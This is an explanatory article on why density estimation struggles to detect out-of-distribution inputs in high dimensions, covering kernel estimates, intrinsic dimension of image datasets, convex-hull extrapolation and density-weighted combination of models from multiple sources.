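# Density estimation for out-of-distribution detection: why it fails on high-dimensional inputs and what learned representations change

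## Judging inputs by the density of the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution, and all others are called OOD. The task matters because good test results are evidence only that a model will do well on similar data. RBC Borealis, the AI research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, gives the example of a classifier trained to sort English restaurant reviews into positive and negative. If it receives a text in Hungarian, it will still return one of those two labels. A medical system trained on CT scans has the same problem when it receives an MRI scan, and its mistakes could do more harm.

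A classifier's own confidence is a poor way to detect inputs unlike its training data. Most classifiers divide a total probability of one among the classes they have, with no option for "none of these". *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021) describes a classifier that receives a photograph of a bird when its training data contained nothing similar. Ideally it would give every class the same probability, but both theory (for one common type of neural network) and experiments show one class getting a high probability. Even rotating a handwritten digit can lead a network to a confident wrong answer, according to an earlier finding cited in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018).

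### Bishop's proposal

Christopher Bishop proposed a separate check in 1994, in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. His test case was a neural network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Industrial users had trouble showing that such a network would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop considered novel inputs an important potential source of errors.

Hodge and Austin (2004), in a survey of outlier detection, set out the reasoning. Training adjusts the network's output y(x) to bring down its squared error. With plenty of data, the part of that error which the network can do anything about is

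∫ [y(x) − ⟨t|x⟩]² p(x) dx

where ⟨t|x⟩ is the average correct answer for input x and p(x) is the density of the training inputs at x. The formula multiplies the mistake at each x by p(x). Where the density is high, a mistake costs a lot and training removes it. Where the density is close to zero, the output could be almost anything at almost no cost. So p(x) measures how tightly training constrained the network at x, and the rule follows: fit a density to the training inputs, pick a threshold, and refuse to trust the prediction for any input whose density falls below it. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits Bishop with the first proposal of this kind.

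A model can make errors where training data are sparse, but low density does not itself cause them. A straight line fitted to data with a truly linear relationship stays accurate far beyond the last data point. Low density is still an attractive warning sign, partly because using it requires no examples of what might go wrong. Tarassenko, Nairac and colleagues, in *Novelty detection in jet engines*, applied the same idea to engine vibrations during acceptance tests, where the data come from healthy engines. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of systems that may decline to answer, recommends density models as separate filters for novel inputs that leave the predictor unchanged.

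Choosing the density threshold is difficult without examples of novel inputs. *Feature Extraction for Novelty Detection in Network Traffic* (2020) points out that when all the training data are normal, there is no way to estimate from them how many novel inputs the test will miss. The usual solution is to fix the false-alarm rate, which is the share of in-distribution inputs that the test flags. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) does this for a different score, and the same method works for density. For a false-alarm rate of about 5%, one can hold out 1,000 in-distribution inputs, compute the density at each, and set the threshold at the value that 50 of them fall below. The share of unfamiliar inputs that the test flags will depend on where they lie, which cannot be determined from in-distribution data.

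### Density, mass and support

A density is probability per unit of volume at a point, where "volume" means length in one dimension and area in two. Adding up the density over a region's volume gives the region's probability mass, which is the probability that a sample lands there. As Nalisnick and colleagues stress, the density at a single point is not a probability and can be far greater than one.

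A region can have high density and still contain few of the samples, because density is probability mass divided by volume. Suppose a quantity is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in 99% of cases and evenly between 2 and 2.0001 in the remaining 1%. The density is 0.99 on the long interval and 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100 on the short one, so it is about a hundred times as high where only one sample in a hundred falls. In high dimensions, the same mismatch between density and mass arises without a contrived example, because volumes differ enormously from region to region.

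The support of a distribution is the smallest closed region that contains all of its probability. In the example, the support is the two intervals, and the density is zero everywhere else. The support of a Gaussian, or bell curve, is the whole line, because its density gets very small far from the centre but never reaches zero.

Density also depends on the coordinates. Suppose we stretch the axis beyond 2 by a factor of 10,000. The short interval now has length 1, and its density drops from 100 to 0.01, below the long interval's 0.99. This reverses the ranking of the two intervals, even though the samples are the same and the short interval still has 1% of the mass. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate the same reversal with a smooth transformation and conclude that density-based detection always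 depends on the space in which one measures density.

That dependence limits the best theoretical argument for Bishop's rule. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for telling two known distributions apart is the ratio of their densities. If OOD inputs are spread evenly over the region where the training density is positive, their own density is constant there, so the ratio depends only on the training density and no ranking of inputs can beat the ranking by low density. Järve and colleagues prove this, building on Bishop's version for a single threshold. But whether inputs are spread evenly also depends on the coordinates. Images spread evenly over all possible pixel values would almost all look like television static, which deployed models do not usually receive. Järve and colleagues conjecture that some change of space always makes the assumption true.

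Raw densities have no common scale. The highest density of a standard Gaussian is 0.0635 in three dimensions and 0.0016 in seven, so a cut-off that is sensible in one space is meaningless in the other. One can instead judge an input by a probability mass, the probability that a random sample has the input's density or less. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2013), who worked on monitoring hospital patients, define this probability in *Extending the Generalised Pareto Distribution for Novelty Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces*. The threshold recipe above estimates it from held-out data.

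### Estimating a density from data

The simplest general method is the kernel density estimate, which some of the older literature calls Parzen windows. It places a small bump on every training point and averages the bumps. With N training points x₁, …, x_N in d dimensions, Younes (2025), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, writes it as

p̂(x) = (1/N) · Σₖ (1/σᵈ) · K((x − xₖ)/σ)

where the sum runs over the training points, K is the shape of the bump, usually a Gaussian, and σ is its width, the bandwidth.

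Suppose the training points are 1, 2 and 4 on a line and the bandwidth is 1. A test point at 3 is 2 away from the first training point and 1 away from each of the others. The standard Gaussian has a height of 0.054 at distance 2 and 0.242 at distance 1, so the density estimate at 3 is (0.054 + 0.242 + 0.242)/3, or about 0.179. At 8 the estimate is about 0.00004, nearly all of it from the Gaussian centered on 4. A threshold of 0.01 would pass the test point at 3 and flag the one at 8.

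Reducing the bandwidth to 0.25 lowers the estimate at 3 from 0.179 to 0.0004, so the same threshold now flags that point. Only the assumption about how far each training point raises the density around it has changed. Younes describes a trade-off in which narrow bumps make the estimate follow random variation in the sample, while wide ones smooth away real structure. More data allow narrower bumps, but the number of points needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension.

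For images and other large inputs, researchers use neural networks. A normalising flow is an invertible function f, built from many simple layers, that maps inputs to points that should follow a standard Gaussian. The density of an input x is the Gaussian density at f(x), multiplied by the factor by which f stretches volume around x. Both can be computed, so a flow gives the exact density under the model it defines, though that model may fit the data poorly. Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN, which predict each pixel from the ones before it, are exact in the same sense.

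A variational autoencoder (VAE) has one network that maps an input to a range of plausible short codes and another that maps a code to a range of plausible inputs. The density of an input is an average over every code that might have produced it. Because this average is intractable, practitioners compute a lower bound on its logarithm instead. The bound can be looser for some inputs than for others, so ranking inputs by the bound may give a different order than ranking them by density.

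Diffusion models learn to remove noise that the training procedure adds to inputs in gradual steps. They also give a lower bound on the likelihood. Järve and colleagues get a more accurate estimate by solving a differential equation that smoothly transforms the input into pure noise and tracking the change in volume along the way. They call the result an exact likelihood, but note that it is exact only up to the accuracy of the numerical solution.

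### The image sets, and how to score a detector

Researchers usually test OOD detection by training a model on one public image dataset and using another as the unfamiliar data. The same few datasets recur throughout the literature. Each pixel value is one input dimension, so a colour image has three dimensions per pixel.

| Image set | What the images show | Usual size | Input dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
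| MNIST | handwritten digits, in grey | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| FashionMNIST | items of clothing, in grey | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| SVHN | house numbers in street photographs | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10 | ten classes of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | a hundred classes of objects, animals, plants and scenes | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet | photographs, in 1,000 classes in the common version | varies; often 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 at that size |

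Some pairs of datasets are much harder to tell apart than others. A person can easily distinguish the dogs and trucks in CIFAR-10 from the house numbers in SVHN. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are harder to separate because both contain small colour photographs that differ only in subject matter. Comparing pixel densities between ImageNet and these datasets requires shrinking the ImageNet images to 32 × 32, because densities in spaces of different dimension are not comparable.

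The standard measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. For example, if three in-distribution inputs have unusualness scores of 1, 2 and 5, and two OOD inputs have scores of 4 and 6, there are six pairs to compare. The OOD input with score 6 scores higher than all three in-distribution inputs, and the one with score 4 scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. A value well under 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank in-distribution inputs as more unusual than OOD ones. This can happen because image models can give unfamiliar images higher densities than their own training data.

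The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors whose scores have different scales. However, a good AUROC does not determine a threshold, and the value applies only to the OOD set used in the test.

### Which space to measure in

Most points in a space of 3,072 pixel values look like static, and photographs take up a vanishingly small part of it. The manifold hypothesis is that real data lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer independent directions than the space around it. The number of those directions is the intrinsic dimension. Photographs of a cup on a turntable, taken under fixed light from a fixed camera, have thousands of pixels but differ only in the cup's angle, so they trace out a curve and have an intrinsic dimension of 1. Younes mentions this kind of structure as a reason why data that appear high-dimensional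 may be simpler than they seem, and adds that the analyst does not know the structure in advance.

If the hypothesis is right and a few directions account for the data, there may be enough training points to estimate a density along those directions. But a curve has no volume in pixel space, so data that lay exactly on one would have no finite density there. A model fitted to such data in pixel space could increase its density without limit by concentrating probability ever closer to the curve.

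This is why it is appealing to map inputs into another space before fitting a density. An encoder is a learned function that turns an input into a shorter vector, called the input's representation or features. The space of representations is called the latent space. One can train an encoder to compress inputs so that a second network can rebuild them, or reuse the inner layers of a trained classifier, and then fit the density to the representations. A 3,072-dimensional image might have a representation with a few hundred dimensions, and distances between representations may reflect what the pictures show better than distances between pixels do.

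Whether an input counts as familiar now depends on the encoder. An input is covered when enough training data lie near it, in the space used, to give a positive and usable density estimate. An estimate can be positive without being usable. In the example with training points 1, 2 and 4, the Gaussian bumps give a positive density even at the point 100, but the value has about two thousand zeros after the decimal point, and an ordinary computer rounds it to zero. Working with logarithms avoids the rounding, but the result reflects the shape of a Gaussian's tail and contains almost no information about the data.

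An encoder can create coverage in two ways. It may drop variation that is irrelevant to the task, such as the exact shade of a background, and so bring an input close to training data that it does resemble. Or it may drop the features that made the input unfamiliar. An encoder for restaurant reviews that kept only the length of the text and the number of exclamation marks would place the Hungarian review among the English ones, at a high density, but the classifier would be no better at classifying it. The question is therefore in which space, if any, the density of the training data can distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

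## Estimating a Gaussian density as the dimension grows

The most direct way to apply Bishop's rule is to estimate the density in the input space, without an encoder. The kernel estimate suits this because it assumes little about the data. A standard Gaussian is about the easiest density to estimate, because it has one smooth peak and no gaps or edges. If the method needs too many points even for a Gaussian, it is unlikely to work on photographs.

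### Bias and variance

Suppose N training points come from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and a bump of width σ sits on each of them. Averaged over many possible training sets, the estimate at a point x is a blurred version of the true density, and the difference between the two is the bias. Younes works out its size by expanding the density around x. The slope of the density drops out, since a symmetric bump takes in as much higher ground on one side as lower ground on the other. The leading term comes from the curvature:

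bias ≈ (σ²/2) · M(x)

where M(x) combines the second derivatives of the density at x. The squared bias therefore grows like σ⁴.

Any single training set also gives an estimate that differs from this average by chance. Only the points within roughly one bandwidth of x contribute much. Their neighbourhood has a volume proportional to σᵈ, so it holds a number of points proportional to N σᵈ, and the fewer the points, the noisier the estimate:

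variance ≈ S · p(x) / (N σᵈ)

where S depends on the shape of the bump.

The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, which has the form A σ⁴ + B/(N σᵈ). Setting its derivative with respect to σ to zero gives a best bandwidth proportional to N^(−1/(4+d)). At that bandwidth both terms shrink at the same rate, and the squared error is proportional to

N^(−4/(4+d))

Ten times as much data cuts the squared error by a factor of about 6 in one dimension and 1.9 in ten dimensions, but by only about 8% in 100 dimensions.

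If we ignore constants, the squared error with 100 points in one dimension is 100^(−0.8), or 0.025. Reaching the same error in d dimensions takes 10^(0.4 · (4+d)) points, so each added dimension multiplies the requirement by about 2.5. Ten dimensions require 400,000 points (10^5.6), and 100 dimensions require 4 × 10⁴¹. A CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions, which would require about 10¹²³⁰ points, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

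### What the constants hide

These figures are too optimistic. Nagler and Czado (2016), in *Evading the curse of dimensionality in nonparametric density estimation*, cite a textbook calculation for the same Gaussian target. In that calculation, a kernel estimate needs more than a million points in ten dimensions to match the accuracy of 50 points in one, whereas the formula without constants gives about 57,000.

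Part of the difficulty is that the densities are so small. In ten dimensions, a standard Gaussian peaks at about 0.0001, so an estimate of zero everywhere would never be off by more than that. A small squared error therefore indicates a good estimate only if it is small relative to the density.

For Gaussian bumps and a Gaussian target, the average estimate at the centre is exactly the true density multiplied by (1 + σ²)^(−d/2), where σ is the bandwidth and d is the dimension. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the average estimate is 89% of the true value in one dimension, 33% in ten and about 0.001% in 100. To keep the bias down, the bandwidth has to shrink as the dimension grows, but then fewer points fall within it and the variance rises.

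Bernard Silverman's 1986 textbook on density estimation uses the criterion that the mean squared relative error at the centre be at most 0.1, which means a typical error of about a third of the true density. With the best bandwidth for each dimension, meeting this criterion takes 4 points in one dimension, 19 in two, 768 in five, about 842,000 in ten and about 2 × 10¹³ in 20.

A detector can work with inaccurate densities, though, as long as they rank inputs correctly. For a Gaussian, the blurring preserves the ranking, because the blurred density is a wider Gaussian that still falls with distance from the centre. With a very wide bandwidth, the estimate would rank inputs almost exactly by their distance from the average training point, which is correct here only because the data form one round cluster. If the data formed two separate clusters, an input in the empty space between them could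 get the highest estimated density. Anyone who does not know the shape of the data in advance therefore needs a bandwidth narrow enough to show such gaps, and narrow bandwidths are the reason the method needs so much data.

### Stone's limit

A more sophisticated general-purpose estimator would not help much. Charles Stone proved that no estimator's worst-case error over densities with p continuous derivatives can shrink faster than N^(−p/(2p+d)). With p = 2, the limit is N^(−2/(4+d)) for the error and N^(−4/(4+d)) for the squared error, which is the rate of the kernel estimate.

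Assuming more smoothness improves the exponent. If the density had as many derivatives as dimensions, the limit would be N^(−1/3) whatever the dimension. To benefit from the extra smoothness, a kernel estimate needs bumps that dip below zero, which can produce negative density estimates, as McDonald (2017) points out in *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension*. The guarantee would also cover only densities that are that smooth.

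Stone's limit treats the dimension as fixed while the data grow. McDonald lets both grow and finds that accuracy gets worse even faster than the simple formula implies. For densities of smoothness β (a generalisation of the number of derivatives), the worst-case error is of the order of

(dᵈ / N^β)^(1/(2β+d))

The new part is the factor dᵈ, which is ten billion in ten dimensions. The result leaves other constants open, so this is not a count of the points needed. McDonald also proves that a kernel estimate can reach this rate, so the bound is not merely the result of a loose proof. The error goes to zero only if the dimension grows slightly more slowly than the logarithm of the number of points. Doubling the dimension therefore requires more than the square of the original number of points.

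All of this follows from not knowing the shape of the density. McDonald contrasts it with the parametric case, in which the analyst knows the formula for the density and only has to estimate its parameters. The squared error is then of the order of d/N. Ignoring constants, someone who knew that the data were Gaussian could reach a squared error of 0.025 with about 400 points in ten dimensions and about 120,000 in 3,072. A full covariance matrix adds about 4.7 million parameters in 3,072 dimensions, but their number grows with the square of the dimension, not exponentially. So high dimension greatly increases the amount of data needed mainly when the formula is unknown, as it is for photographs.

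In McDonald's example from brain imaging, one scan can contain about 30,000 small cubes of tissue, and each person has fewer scans than that. Researchers therefore average the cubes into 20 to 200 regions and assume that the averages are Gaussian. They cannot check this assumption without estimating the density, which they made the assumption to avoid.

### When nearby points are no longer near

The kernel estimate struggles as the dimension grows because neighbourhoods that hold enough data become too large. If data are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube that holds 10% of them has volume 0.1 and sides of length 0.1^(1/d). That length is 0.1 on a line, 0.32 in a square, 0.79 in ten dimensions and 0.98 in 100. In 100 dimensions, a neighbourhood that holds a tenth of the data therefore spans nearly the full range of every variable, and the average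 density inside it reveals very little about the density at its centre.

Using a small neighbourhood does not help. In ten dimensions, a cube with a side of 0.1 holds one ten-billionth of the data, so with 50,000 training points it will almost always be empty. A bandwidth of that size would give a new in-distribution input almost no density, because no training point is nearby.

### Outside the convex hull

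Sparsity also affects whether new inputs fall inside the convex hull of the training data, which set off a debate about what neural networks do with new inputs. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. On a flat surface, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. By one common definition, a model interpolates on new inputs inside the hull of its training data and extrapolates on those outside it, and many people expect performance to drop at the boundary.

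In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, new samples almost never fall inside the convex hull of earlier ones. They start from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi that for points spread evenly through a ball, as the dimension d grows, a new point almost surely lands outside the hull of N earlier points unless N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. For 100 dimensions that threshold is about 10¹³.

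Real images gave the same result. Balestriero and colleagues cut patches of increasing size from the centres of MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet images, and counted how many test patches fell inside the hull of the training patches. The share dropped exponentially with patch size and was negligible well before the patches covered the full image. They also tested random subsets of the 512 features that a ResNet-18, a standard image network, computes after training on ImageNet. The share of CIFAR test images inside the hull was 92% with 10 features, 21% with 20 and zero with 30.

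The test images come from the same distribution as the training images, and good networks classify most of them correctly, so an input outside the hull is not necessarily OOD or even difficult. Balestriero and colleagues similarly conclude that the hull cannot explain why models do well on some data and badly on others, since nearly all new samples lie outside it, and that the field needs a better geometric definition of extrapolation. The word "extrapolation" might suggest that networks can cope with truly unfamiliar inputs, but their result is not evidence of that.

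An input inside the hull doesn't necessarily resemble the training data either. For example, the average of all the training images lies deep inside the hull but is a blur that resembles none of them.

An input's distance from the convex hull of the training set may be more informative than whether it lies outside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compares CIFAR-10 with a version with the pixels of every image randomly shuffled. Test images fall outside the training hull in both versions, but the real ones lie much closer to it than the shuffled ones. Groups of similar training images form a surface near each real test image, and shuffling destroys that surface.

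Like density, the hull depends on the space. Suppose the cup on a turntable is photographed at 30° and at 60°. A photograph at 45° lies between the two in angle but outside their hull in pixel space, because that hull contains only blends of the two images, and a blend shows two semi-transparent cups. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) makes this objection to the 2021 paper and tests it on small classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

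Each of his classifiers had a last hidden layer of 128 units. He trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs it, on the activity of that layer. When he fed the reconstructed activity back into the classifier, four to eight numbers were enough to preserve its accuracy. In the space of those numbers, the great majority of test points lay inside the training hull. Even there, measures of closeness to the training points were a better guide to accuracy than hull membership, which is more encouraging for anyone who hopes to use density as a warning sign.

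### Rates that follow the intrinsic dimension

The turntable photographs also suggest a way to avoid Stone's limit. Because they trace out a curve, a small ball of radius r around one of them contains a share of the data proportional to r rather than rᵈ, where d is the number of pixels. If the data lie on a manifold of intrinsic dimension m, the share is proportional to rᵐ. The variance of a kernel estimate depends on how many points fall within a bandwidth, so it should depend on m rather than d.

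Kim, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of the Kernel Density Estimator Adaptive to Intrinsic Volume Dimension*, make this precise. They define a distribution's volume dimension by how fast the probability of a small ball shrinks with its radius, at the place where it shrinks most slowly. For a bounded density on a well-behaved manifold, it equals m. Leaving out logarithms, they show that the random error of the kernel estimate is at most about

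1 / √(N σ^(2d−m))

The ambient dimension d still appears in the error, but only because the usual formula divides by σᵈ, which is the wrong unit of volume for data on an m-dimensional surface. Dividing by σᵐ instead gives an error of about 1/√(N σᵐ), which does not depend on d.

Their bound covers only the distance between the estimate and the blurred density, so it leaves out the bias. Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024) write in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* that most ways around the curse replace d in the exponent with a smaller effective dimension. They list Pelletier (2005) and Ozakin and Gray (2009) among the papers that do this for manifolds. For a smooth density on a smooth m-dimensional manifold, the squared error becomes N^(−4/(4+m)).

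These rates describe how well one can estimate the density on the manifold, but many of the unfamiliar inputs an OOD detector should flag will lie off it, where the estimate mostly reflects the tails of the bumps.

### How many dimensions images have

To use the better rate, we need to know m. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimate it from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. The idea is that in a high-dimensional space, a slightly larger ball catches many more points, so the second, third and fourth neighbours are hardly further away than the first. If Tⱼ is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the local estimate from k neighbours is

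m̂ = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σⱼ log(T_k/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹

with the sum running from j = 1 to k − 1. For neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, this gives a dimension of about 1.3. For neighbours at 1, 1.1 and 1.2, it gives 7.4. Pope and colleagues combine the local values by averaging their inverses over the dataset.

The table shows their estimates for five image sets. It also shows how many points each set would need, by the formula 10^(0.4 · (4+m)), to match our benchmark, the accuracy that 100 points give in one dimension.

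| Image set | Intrinsic dimension, k = 3 | Intrinsic dimension, k = 20 | Points for the benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 13 | 25,000 to 6 million |
| SVHN | 9 | 19 | 160,000 to 1.6 billion |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 23 | 1 million to 63 billion |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 26 | 6 million to 10¹² |
| ImageNet | 26 | 43 | 10¹² to 6 × 10¹⁸ |

The estimates are far below the number of pixels, but they are uncertain. Using 20 neighbours instead of 3 doubles the estimate for CIFAR-10. With more neighbours, the estimate varies less but has a larger upward bias. The method also assumes that the density is constant within each small neighbourhood, and Pope and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure real images are sampled from near a manifold.

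They checked the method on images whose intrinsic dimension had a known upper limit. A generative network produced pictures of basenji dogs while only ten of its input numbers varied, so the pictures could have at most ten intrinsic dimensions, and the estimates settled around ten. Resolution and variety also seem to affect the estimates, which were only about 15 to 22 for pairs of ImageNet classes shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024), which compares natural and medical images, uses the same estimator, with k = 20.

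Intrinsic dimension seems to affect how much data a network needs. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers to tell generated images of basenjis from generated images of beagles. Raising the intrinsic dimension of the images from 16 to 128 increased the number of examples the classifiers needed to reach the same test error. Enlarging the images from 16 × 16 to 256 × 256 pixels without adding variation hardly changed that number.

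This reduction is still too small for density estimation. If CIFAR-10 has 26 intrinsic dimensions, the kernel estimate needs about 10¹² images, 20 million times as many as the training set contains. Even at the low estimate of 13 dimensions, it needs over a hundred times as many. The reduction from 10¹²³⁰ to 10¹² therefore cannot by itself explain how models trained on 50,000 images learn anything useful about the density of such images.

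### Other kinds of structure

A density can also be easier to estimate without any manifold structure, if it varies with only a few of the coordinates and is locally flat in the rest. A kernel estimate can then use a wide bandwidth in the flat directions, where smoothing causes no bias, and a narrow one elsewhere. *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation* (Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard, 2021) gives an algorithm that finds the relevant coordinates by adjusting the bandwidth one coordinate at a time, based on how strongly the estimate responds. If r coordinates matter, the error shrinks almost as fast as it would in r dimensions, and the user does not need to know r. The method is of limited use for photographs, because nearly every pixel matters.

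A more flexible assumption concerns how variables depend on one another. The coordinates of a standard Gaussian are independent, so its density is a product of d one-dimensional densities, and one can estimate each of them separately from the same few hundred points. The small errors multiply, but the number of points needed no longer grows exponentially with d. Nagler and Czado extend this idea to dependent variables by writing a density as a product of one-variable densities and factors that each link a pair of variables, some of them after accounting for other variables. They assume that the form of each link does not change with the values of those other variables. Under this assumption, no factor has more than two dimensions and the rate of convergence does not depend on d. The assumption holds exactly for Gaussians with any correlations. In simulations where it failed badly, the method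 was still more accurate than the ordinary kernel estimate once there were more than a few variables.

Vandermeulen and colleagues assume a structure closer to that of images, in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbours in some graph, such as a grid of pixels. A quantity they call graph resilience then replaces the dimension. It is the smallest number of rounds needed to remove every variable when each round removes one variable from every connected piece of the graph. A chain of seven variables takes three rounds, which remove the middle variable, then the middle of each remaining piece of three, then the last four. The density of a sequence of seven measurements with this structure is therefore about as hard to estimate as a general density in three dimensions.

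For a square grid, the resilience r is of the order of √d. Vandermeulen and colleagues conclude from the correlations between pixels in CIFAR-10 that a grid is a valid model for these images. For an error of ε, the method then needs roughly (1/ε)^(r+2) points. With r = 32 for a 32 × 32 grid and ε = 0.1, that is 10³⁴ points, which is far fewer than without the grid model but still too many to collect.

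### Worst cases and actual cases

Real images probably have several of these kinds of structure at once, and others that no theorem covers yet. Stone's limit does not rule out success on them, because it is a minimax result, meaning that for every estimator there is some smooth density in the class on which it converges this slowly. That density may be nothing like the distribution of photographs. As Younes observes, such results do not show how often an estimator does better than its worst case, and different estimators can do badly on different densities.

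The kernel estimate is an exception because its slow rate applies to nearly every density, including easy ones. The derivation of its error assumed almost nothing about the density except that it was smooth. This is why the estimate needs 842,000 points for a ten-dimensional Gaussian, and Younes concludes that it is a poor choice in high dimensions. A neural network builds in much stronger assumptions, for instance that the same small patterns can appear anywhere in a picture. If those assumptions suit photographs, the network can estimate their density from far fewer images than the worst case would require, without contradicting Stone's result. Vandermeulen and colleagues take the practical success of generative models as a sign that high-dimensional density estimation is more tractable than the classical rates suggest.

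## Combining models when an input has zero density under all of them

A detector compares an input's density with a threshold, so it simply flags an input whose estimated density is zero. But methods that divide by densities can give an undefined result when a density is zero. This happens in multiple-source adaptation, which aims to combine several predictors trained on different data into one that works on any mixture of those sources.

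Pooling the data and training a single model would be simpler, but it is often impossible. For example, privacy rules may prevent merging patient data from different hospitals, even though each hospital has a trained model (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2020, *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation*).

### Weighting each model by its training density

Suppose there are p sources. Let Dₖ(x) be the density of source k's inputs at x, and hₖ(x) the prediction of the model for that source. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, analyse a rule that they had introduced in 2008:

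h(x) = Σₖ [ zₖ Dₖ(x) / Σⱼ zⱼ Dⱼ(x) ] · hₖ(x)

The numbers zₖ are fixed and sum to one. At each input, a model gets more weight the denser its training data is there. For example, if two models have equal zₖ and their training densities at an input are 3 and 1, their weights are 75% and 25%, so predictions of 10 and 20 combine to 12.5.

The rule has a guarantee if each model has an average loss of at most ε on its own source and the correct answer for an input does not depend on the source. Some choice of z then gives a combined predictor whose loss exceeds ε by at most an arbitrarily small amount on every mixture of the sources, even if the mixture is unknown in advance.

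To see why, take a target that mixes the sources in the proportions z. Its density at x is Σⱼ zⱼ Dⱼ(x), which cancels the denominator of the rule. If the loss is convex, as squared error is, the combined predictor's loss on this target is at most an average of each model's loss on its own source, which is at most ε. A fixed-point theorem then shows that some z gives the combined predictor nearly the same loss on every source. Its loss on any mixture is an average of those losses, so it is also at most about ε.

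This guarantee does not hold for fixed weights. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, prove this with an example that has only two inputs, a and b. One source always produces a, with the correct answer 0, and its model always predicts 0. The other source always produces b, with the correct answer 1, and its model always predicts 1, so each model is perfect on its own source. If we give the second model a fixed weight w, the combination predicts w for both inputs. On an even mixture of the two sources, its mean squared error is ½w² + ½(1 − w)², which is never below ¼. The density-weighted rule makes no errors because only one source has nonzero density at each input, so the rule uses only that source's model.

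The difference is also large in practice. Hoffman and colleagues trained separate digit-recognition networks on SVHN, MNIST and USPS, another set of handwritten digits. On a test set combining all three, an equal average of the networks had 80.7% accuracy, while the density-weighted rule had 93.6%. A single network trained on the pooled data reached 93.3%.

### Four ways to reach zero

If every density is zero at x, the rule becomes 0/0. Mansour and colleagues define the output as 0 in that case, so the rule is defined for every input, but the prediction is arbitrary. A model of house prices, for example, would predict a price of zero. The guarantee still holds because any mixture of the sources assigns zero probability to the set of inputs where every source density is zero.

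They also prove a bound for targets that are not mixtures. In its simplest form, the loss is at most about cε if the target's density is nowhere more than c times that of some mixture of the sources. In one of their experiments, the inputs form four clusters, one in each quadrant of the plane. Each of the two sources contains three clusters, and the target contains all four. No mixture of the sources equals the target, but c is only 1.5. Each source's own classifier gets at least one whole quadrant wrong, while the density-weighted rule picks a suitable classifier for each quadrant. If the target had any probability where both sources had none, c, and therefore the bound, would be infinite.

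A zero can arise in four ways, which call for different responses:

- **The input lies outside every true support.** If one source spreads its inputs evenly between 0 and 1 and another between 2 and 3, an input of 5 has zero density under both. More data or more precise arithmetic will not change this. Neither model has any evidence about such inputs, so the sensible response is usually to decline to predict.
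- **The data fill only a surface without volume.** In the turntable example, a little camera noise moves a new photograph off the curve of training images, where the density is zero, even if a person could not tell it from a training image. This zero is no sign of unfamiliarity, and the remedy is to measure density along the surface.
- **A kernel of limited width reaches no training point.** Some kernels are exactly zero beyond a certain distance. With training points at 1, 2 and 4 and bumps that extend 0.5 to either side, the estimate at 3 is zero, though 3 may be a perfectly ordinary input. More data would fill the gap in one dimension, but small neighbourhoods are almost always empty in high dimensions.
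- **The computer rounds a tiny number to zero.** A Gaussian bump is positive everywhere, so this zero exists only in the machine.

Rounding is easy to overlook because the theory does not include it. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017) note in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* that their guarantee requires the target's support to lie inside the support of the estimated densities. They list kernel density estimation among the methods that meet this requirement. Gaussian kernels meet it in theory because they are positive everywhere, but in pixel space a computer will often round the density to zero.

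### Underflow in pixel space

Take a test image and a training image with 3,072 pixel values each, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the root-mean-square difference between their pixels is 0.25 and the bandwidth is 0.1. The squared distance between the images is 3,072 × 0.25² = 192, so the Gaussian bump contains the factor

exp(−192 / (2 × 0.1²)) = exp(−9,600)

This factor is about 10⁻⁴¹⁶⁹. Double precision, the usual format for such calculations, has no positive numbers below roughly exp(−745), so the computer rounds the factor to zero. If every training image from every source is at least this far away, every density is zero and the program returns "not a number".

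The factor stays above zero only if at least one training image lies within a root-mean-square difference of about 0.07 from the test image, and many in-distribution images may have no neighbour that close.

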